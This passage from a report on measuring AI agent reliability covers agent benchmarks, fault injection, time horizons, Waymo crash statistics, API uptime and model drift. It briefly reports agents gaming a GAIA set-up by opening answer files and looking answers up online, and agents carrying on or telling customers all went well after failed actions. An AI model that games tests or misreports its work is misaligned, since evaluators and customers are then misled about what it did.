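| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or the request has different wording |
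| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of tasks it gets right. Princeton's *Methodology* calculates it by sorting tasks into ten confidence bands and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each band. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

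An assistant that gets 70% of cases right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its discrimination is only 0.5, so the shop can't use its confidence to decide which cases to send to staff. Another assistant also gets 70% right, but reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 30% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is worse, with an average gap of 12.5 percentage points, but its discrimination is a perfect 1, so it would be far more useful to the shop. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. This version is one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which gives the first assistant 0.79 and the second 0.97.

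Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and booking changes. It originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

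Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with tool and login faults injected with 20% probability, and with changes such as renamed data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### What the 15 models scored

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, combines the results from both sets of tasks.

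| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of accuracy kept under tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months in which these models came out, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks have a clearer structure than GAIA's open-ended research questions.

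Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not kept up. The most accurate agent on the dashboard gets 80% of tasks right, but its discrimination is 0.54, tied for the lowest. A shop that used this agent's confidence to choose which refunds staff should review would do little better than choosing at random.

Consistency across repeated runs remains low. Agents tend to choose similar actions but perform them in a different order, and their costs vary widely. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

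Most agents handled tool faults well but reworded requests less well. The agent with the highest overall reliability lost no accuracy under tool faults but kept only 84% of its accuracy when requests were reworded. This is a serious weakness in customer service, where customers phrase the same complaint in different ways.

The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, the average violation scored worse than "medium" for nine of the 15 agents.

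The consistency scores depend partly on accuracy. The weakest agent, with 17% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, largely because it nearly always fails. Any agent with 17% accuracy must score at least 0.44, whereas one with 50% accuracy could score 0, so consistency is best compared between agents of similar accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two sets of tasks and one agent program for each, and their choice of measures is partly subjective. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes. They also turned off randomness wherever they could, so agents that need some randomness to perform well may be less consistent in practice.

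### Whether better models make reliability tests unnecessary

Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how easy their failures are to predict and prevent. One objection to this work is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, since an agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

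The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, but at 99% it must be between 95% and 99%. Raising accuracy to that level therefore also raises consistency, but the remaining failures can still be severe, and the agents may not recognise them. For example, an assistant that handles 99% of refunds correctly could still be fully confident each time it pays an impostor.

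The newest models on the dashboard in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All the newly added models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Newer models on business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its test, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of office support. Each agent works with its own copy of the company's databases and talks to a simulated customer or employee, who reveals some facts only when asked. Code checks the final state of the records. A refund task, for example, counts as a success only if the right order has the right refund and nobody else's record has changed.

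Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, averaged 57.4% but solved only 17.6% of tasks on all 20 attempts.

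The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time, so on 78% of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, is useful when someone can recognise the good attempt and discard the rest, as with a computer program that can be checked by running its tests. It doesn't suit customer refunds, because a shop can't try a refund 20 times on a real customer and keep the best result.

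Li and colleagues do not report outcome consistency, but their figures are enough to estimate it. If m is the average success rate and v is the variance of success rates across tasks, then outcome consistency equals

4v + (2m − 1)²,

and the published standard errors give v.

| Model | Average success | Estimated outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.63 |
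| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0.51 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than two older OpenAI models but was much more consistent. Consistency can therefore improve even when accuracy does not, which is a reason to measure the two separately. The result also suggests that consistency may be improving faster in the latest models than Rabanser and colleagues found in earlier ones, although this is only one test.

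In about 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs, and 96% of Opus 5's, the main problem was that the agent did not recover after a tool returned an error, a lookup found nothing, or a condition for an action was not met. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Wrong changes to records were the main problem in 2% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 28% for the older o3-pro. Wrong changes are especially dangerous because the agent may tell the customer that everything went well.

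An agent's success rate in one industry is also weak evidence of how well it will do in another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail attempts but only 8% of car insurance attempts.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs with reworded requests and injected faults. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original requests. Success fell to 88.1%, and the failure rate almost quadrupled, when Gupta paraphrased the requests, added irrelevant details and had the user correct something midway.

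Gupta also compared a simple agent design with one that reflects on its mistakes before trying again. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The test used only 20 tasks and two runs per setting, and both models tested are now old.

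Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, which covers a wider range of faults. It intercepts a language model's replies and damages them before the agent program receives them. Its 65 settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on the first few calls, at random or on every call.

The effects depended heavily on how the agents were organised. MapCoder, in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work in sequence, lost an average of 49 percentage points on a programming test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In such a sequence, a damaged plan at the start spoils all the later work. Three other systems, in which several agents debate or revise their work, lost 18 to 24 points.

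AgentChaos goes further and states that the systems rank in the same order whichever of four models they use. Its own figures contradict this, because although MapCoder always does worst, the order of the other three changes from one model to the next.

Of the injected faults, cutting a reply short did the most damage, because the remaining text can look like a complete answer. Automatic diagnosis afterwards identified this fault correctly only 4.3% of the time. Server errors and timeouts did less damage because agents notice them and try again.

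This helps to explain why the agents in the Princeton study coped so well with faults, most of which were easy to detect. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar difference. Its five agent set-ups passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. If the order database is down, the refund assistant can apologise and try later. But if the database returns last week's record, the assistant has no obvious reason to doubt it and may refund an order twice.

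Fault tests show how an agent responds to a fault, but the failure rate in use also depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose visible timeouts affect 2% of refund requests and the agent mishandles 1% of those, while outdated records affect 0.1% of requests and the agent mishandles half of those. Outdated records then cause 0.05% of all requests to fail and timeouts only 0.02%, even though timeouts are 20 times as common.

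Realistic fault frequencies are hard to obtain. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) takes its mix of faults from problems reported in 1,774 public code repositories for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The paper recommends using the mix as a stress test and not to certify agents, because people report some kinds of problem more than others.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

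A language model produces text one token at a time, usually by choosing at random among likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model takes the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

One cause is that computers round the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

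Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same message can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy time than at a quiet one. Rabanser and colleagues also mention variation in how the chip schedules its calculations. These differences rarely matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so one run of the refund assistant might start by looking up the order while another starts by asking the customer a question.

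The known fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower, because the fastest method for a large batch is usually not the fastest for a small one. Only the company that runs the model can make this change, so a shop that rents a model has to rely on its provider.

Identical outputs would make failures easier to reproduce and investigate. They would also give an agent perfect outcome consistency in a test that repeats the exact same input, but the agent would not be right more often. Customers rarely send identical messages, so the assistant could still approve one refund and refuse another because the requests were worded differently. For a system with this fix, testers would learn more from rewording requests than from repeating them.

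### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed at them more often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is the same measure for 80% success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve relating success to the time a human needs.

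For GPT-5, a 2025 model, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the failure rate per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be

137 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 44 minutes.

The actual figure is shorter, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict. Some short tasks are hard for an AI, and length alone does not identify them. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two estimates and extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds. That number is too far from the two estimates to be taken literally, but a company that needs 99% success clearly can't rely on the two-hour figure.

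Horizons have grown quickly since then, and the estimates have become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were left that could show its limits. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

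The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a small difference in ability can move the estimate by many minutes. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore only a rough guide to how fast success declines.

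The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A horizon is an average over different tasks, so it does not distinguish between the two refund assistants with 80% success. An agent could reach its 80% horizon by always solving the same four-fifths of the tasks of that length, or by solving each of them four times in five.

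### Benchmark errors and the limits of these tests

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent will score 95% for both average success and pass^k. Its outcome consistency will still be 1, because it "fails" the same tasks every time. Its calibration will look worse, because its confident, correct answers on the mis-keyed tasks count as overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar effect on τ-bench. When they removed the 24 faulty tasks, accuracy rose and the scores for predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

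Other errors make agents look better than they are. When Princeton's researchers checked their GAIA set-up, they found that agents could open a file containing the right answers, recognise the test's name in file paths, and look up the answers on websites. They blocked all three. They also found that missing software had made agents fail every spreadsheet task. Outside readers found that an early formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results.

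Even a perfect test result can't establish a very low failure rate unless the test includes very many tasks. By the zero-failure bound, a perfect record on the 26 τ-bench tasks would show only that an agent fails on at most about 11% of similar tasks, no matter how many times it repeated each one. A perfect record on Thinkingbox's 507 tasks would lower that limit to about 0.6%. Neither limit applies directly to real use, because the tasks in these tests were not drawn at random from real requests.

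A shop that can do 1,000 test runs will get the most precise failure rate by testing 1,000 different requests once each. Testing 200 requests five times each gives a less precise rate but shows which failures recur. Voting across repeated runs can't correct recurring failures, so the shop needs to clarify its policy, change the model or send such requests to staff.

Repeated runs also help compare two versions of an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one version solves in every run and the other does not. Suppose the new assistant always solves 30 requests that the old one sometimes failed, but sometimes fails 12 that the old one always solved. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The shop should still look at the 12 requests that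 got worse before switching, in case they include the most expensive refunds.

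## Records from driverless cars and online AI services

Tests with repeated runs use tasks that a researcher chose, while records from systems in use cover whatever tasks people actually give those systems, along with rare events that no tester planned. These records are harder to interpret than test results, because conditions keep changing and the company that runs a system usually collects the data about it.

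### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. If the refund assistant makes 30 forbidden payouts in 10,000 requests in November and 45 in 20,000 requests in December, the number rises by half but the rate falls by a quarter, from 0.3% to 0.225%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes the same adjustment for driverless cars. The monthly number of reported incidents was flat and the number per million miles sloped downwards, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States.

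The paper rightly treats that comparison with caution. The incidents it counts include near misses and software glitches that no human driver would report to the police. They also come from several places, whereas the miles come only from California. Both problems make driverless cars look worse than they are. Unreported incidents would have the opposite effect.

Crash rates can be misleading when they are compared in different units. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 75% worse.

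### Disengagements at four companies

Companies that test driverless cars in California have to report disengagements, events in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019, together with the miles each company drove. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
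|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements, but it drove only about 190,000 miles, so its rate was nearly three times Waymo's.

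To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues assumed that a company driving x miles in month t should expect

exp(α + βt) · x

disengagements. Here α sets the initial rate and β sets how fast the rate changes. The usual model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that their variance equals their mean. In a month with nine expected disengagements, the actual number would then typically differ from nine by about three.

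Waymo's monthly figures varied more than that, with a variance about twice the mean, so the ordinary calculation made its trend look more certain than it was. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. After the correction, Waymo's apparent improvement was indistinguishable from no change. Over two years, the corrected interval runs from a 72% fall in the rate to a 28% rise. Cruise's figures needed hardly any correction. Pony AI's needed a larger one than Waymo's, but its rate fell so steeply that the improvement remained clear.

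Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. The correction allows for uneven variation but doesn't explain it. Bad months may have clustered, or the company may have changed its cars or routes. If Waymo moved to busier streets as its software improved, for example, the rate could have stayed flat while the cars got better. Zoox's flat trend is also weak evidence, since the company drove only about 100,000 miles.

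Disengagements are a poor measure of danger because they depend on the test driver, who takes over after a warning from the car or when the situation seems to require it. A nervous driver will produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. A company could lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make testing more dangerous. Disengagement counts also leave out dangerous events in which the driver does nothing, such as when the car passes too close to a cyclist.

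Crashes measure harm more directly than disengagements do, but they are much rarer. Pan and colleagues advise against adding the two together without a model of how severe each event is. Driverless taxis have no test driver to disengage the system, so their safety record has to come mainly from crashes.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts all crashes, whoever was at fault, and reports these reductions:

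- 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death
- 82% fewer crashes with any injury
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle

Waymo's charts include 95% confidence intervals. The company's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Because there were so few of these crashes, the interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 183, it is narrower, from about 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

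Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark but only 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

The most questionable adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, although the share may differ between cities. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such adjustment, so it is stronger evidence.

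In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It based this on an estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes, assuming that each would have injured at least one person. But 841 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 510.

The reduction also varies greatly by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
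|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Other drivers may have caused many of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes by running into a Waymo taxi, but the totals do not separate these cases. The evidence is weakest for head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated. Waymo had 9, compared with 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant.

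*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which provides a partial check that does not depend on any company's mileage. If one type of crash falls more than the rest, its share of all crashes must fall. The results agree with Waymo's earlier finding of especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

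### Criticism of Waymo's comparison

Waymo's own researchers produced much of this evidence, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have objected that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This doesn't undermine the comparison within those areas, but the results may not apply to country roads, freeways or cities with heavy snow.

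Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The results therefore show that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers on average, but not that they are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo says it can't reliably make the second comparison because nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

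Driverless taxis sometimes travel empty, so they have fewer people inside who could get hurt. But an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

The most important limitation for reliability engineers is that Waymo combines the data from all its software and hardware versions. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions contribute much of the data, but a new version could still be worse than the average. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about seven in five million miles instead of three or four, a difference that could easily be chance. Serious crashes would be even less useful for detecting a worse release, since Waymo has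 had only one per 90 million miles. Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each release.

Waymo's low crash rate also describes the whole service, not the driving software alone. A taxi in an unusual situation can request information from a remote worker, and the crash rate might not stay as low if Waymo had fewer of these workers.

### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

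Waymo's 271 million miles is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a driverless fleet would need to show that it matches the human death rate. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance at that rate. If Waymo's taxis were equally dangerous, they would have about a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of at most one. A single death would therefore leave it unproven that the taxis are no deadlier than human drivers.

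Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads rather than only the streets where the taxis drive.

Because many of the same crashes cause both serious injuries and deaths, the large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but doesn't prove it. Waymo also reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that humans had can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

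### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Companies that run online services usually set a service-level objective, a numerical target for availability, speed or quality over a stated period. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. With an objective of 99.9% availability, the budget is 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days.

A team can also count requests instead of minutes. If the refund assistant receives 10,000 requests a month, a 99.9% objective allows ten of them to fail. Counting requests is usually fairer to customers, because an outage at noon affects many more people than one at four in the morning.

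An error budget helps a team decide when to make changes. If most of the budget remains, the team can risk trying a new model. If it has run out, the team postpones new features and works on stability. The team can also set an alarm to go off before the budget runs out. If 5% of requests start to fail, a 0.1% monthly budget will be gone in about 14 hours, so someone should investigate immediately.

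Availability falls when an application needs several services at once. If it depends on three services that are each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent, its own availability is

0.999³ ≈ 99.7%,

which allows about two hours and ten minutes of downtime in 30 days. For the refund assistant, the three services might be the language model, the order database and the payment system. A shop that wants 99.9% overall therefore needs better services or a way to work without one of them. Refunds can wait, so the assistant could store requests during an outage and process them later.

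A second model provider can serve as a backup. If two providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for only about one minute in 30 days. But they may share a supplier. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) describes a fault at the network company Cloudflare that disrupted thousands of websites, including parts of OpenAI's service. If both providers relied on a network that was down 0.05% of the time, an application using them would lose about 22 minutes a month even with a backup. Its developers would also need to test their prompts on the second model before an outage, since prompts that work well on one model may work badly on another.

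### How available the main AI services have been

Model providers publish availability figures on their own status pages. The technology site Notebookcheck collected several of these figures around September 2026. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies digital infrastructure, reported an earlier one for Anthropic's Claude. Each figure covers 90 days. An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.

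| Service | 90 days ending | Availability | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | About September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | About September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | About September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude.ai | About September 2026 | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |

Of these services, only OpenAI's APIs would have met a 99.9% objective. Uptime Institute says businesses would usually consider the April figure for Claude substandard. Payment services appear more reliable. Nordic APIs found almost no incidents on the status page of the payment company Stripe, so the language model may well be the least available part of a refund assistant.

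These figures are averages. According to OpenAI's status-page notice *Users may encounter issues logging in or creating an account* (2026), a customer's availability can differ depending on the subscription, model and features it uses. A shop whose assistant needs one model should therefore measure how often its own requests succeed.

Lists of incidents are even harder to compare. IsDown, a company that tracks status pages, counted 20 incidents totaling about 185 hours at Anthropic in December 2025, and 22 totaling about 183 hours at OpenAI. For February 2026, it counted 55 incidents and 282 hours at Anthropic, against 23 incidents and 80 hours at OpenAI. Many incidents involved higher error rates on particular models while most requests still worked, so Anthropic's 282 hours, or 42% of February, are not a measure of downtime.

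IsDown recorded no incidents for Google's Gemini in December. That could mean the service was excellent or that Google rarely updates its status page. IsDown's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* warns that a provider may report more incidents because it is more open rather than less reliable.

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, proposed applying traditional measures, such as the mean time between failures, to status data from AI services. This can add useful information, because availability doesn't show how often a service fails. If a service runs for an average time u between outages and each outage lasts an average time d, its availability is

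u / (u + d).

A service that runs for 199 hours and then fails for one hour is available 99.5% of the time, and so is one that runs for 19.9 hours and then fails for six minutes. A customer asking a quick question might prefer the second because its outages are shorter. But an AI agent working on a two-hour task has about a 10% chance of an interruption on the second service and a 1% chance on the first, if outages occur at a constant rate. The first service is much better for the agent unless it can save its progress.

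### Objectives for the quality of answers

Uptime does not measure whether answers are right. An availability monitor would have counted the refund assistant's 30 forbidden payouts and 200 wrong refusals as successes, because each decision arrived promptly and without an error message.

A team can set a separate objective for quality, such as at most 0.5% wrong decisions in any 30 days. To check this, staff have to review a random sample of decisions. Reviewing only complaints would miss most payouts to people who were owed nothing, and reviewing only cases where the assistant was unsure would miss its confident mistakes.

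The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose staff check 500 decisions a month and raise an alarm if they find six or more mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, they raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. But if the error rate doubles to 1%, they raise the alarm in only 38% of months. If they check 2,000 decisions and raise the alarm at 16 mistakes, the false alarm rate is about 5%, and they detect a doubling 84% of the time.

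Serious mistakes need their own objective, because with a single error budget, few wrong refusals in a month could hide a rise in forbidden payouts. The shop could instead allow 2% wrong refusals and 0.3% forbidden payouts, and set separate limits on the money lost and the number of cases passed to staff.

Automatic signals can reveal trouble sooner than monthly samples. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system abstains, people override it, and its tools return errors. If staff normally reverse 2% of the assistant's decisions and suddenly reverse 6%, something has probably changed. They also recommend recording the time taken to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions that the system blocks before they take effect.

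Each failure should then lead to a correction and a check that the correction worked. Engineers call this process a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. For an AI application, the correction might be retraining a model, rewriting a policy or narrowing a permission. The team checks it by comparing the failure rate per request before and after the change.

### Drift and silent model updates

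Drift can make an assistant worse without any change to its software. Mishra and colleagues point out that this can happen quickly. Their example is a model that judges the mood of social media posts and starts making mistakes when slang changes.

The model itself may also change. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), the forerunner of the draft TS 25570, describes an application that broke when new versions of a language model changed the format of their output. The developers did not know when changes would come, and had to rewrite their prompts when one broke the application. The outline treats this as a reliability failure of the application, even though for the language model it is a matter of quality or adaptability.

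The outline suggests measuring how often such breaking changes happen. A natural unit of exposure is the update rather than the request, because one bad update can make every request fail. But a single shop will see too few updates for a precise estimate. If it has three breaking changes in a year, the true average could be from about one every 20 months to nine a year. If each of the three takes four hours to fix, the shop loses 12 hours that year, which is more than the just under nine hours a 99.9% objective allows.

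A change of format causes a visible error. A more dangerous update might keep the format but make the model more likely to count a worn jacket as "unused". Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" after repairs because developers intend each version to outperform the last, but a new version can still be worse at handling refunds.

A team can tell drift from a silent update by running a fixed set of requests every day and also checking a sample of new ones. If the assistant gets worse on the fixed set, the model, prompt or tools have probably changed, but if it gets worse only on new requests, the customers or their problems probably have. Developers should not use the fixed set to tune the prompt.

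The shop can avoid many surprises by choosing a fixed model version, if its provider offers one, and testing each replacement before switching. After testing, it can send a small share of requests to the new version before moving the rest. This catches obvious faults such as bad formatting, but 5% of the shop's traffic is only 500 requests a month, which is too few to reliably detect a doubling of a 0.5% error rate. Providers also retire old versions, so the shop will eventually have to switch.

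### How often OpenAI's agents finish real research tasks

Few companies publish success rates for AI agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates these rates for research tasks that its staff handed to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

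The type of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, so an average of the two rates would be a poor estimate for either type.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone. If agents always finished 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would double the success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

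The figures also depend on what counts as success. In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Counting these as successes gives a much higher rate than counting only tasks completed without help. The Rundown AI noted that the September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 60 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

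At a constant failure rate, 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% (46% squared) on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. The agents may recover from some of their mistakes, or researchers may choose long tasks more carefully. Either would raise success on long tasks above the predicted rate, so OpenAI's success rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

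## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

A failure rate shows how often a system fails but not why. To find causes, engineers investigate individual incidents and question the people who build and run AI applications.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

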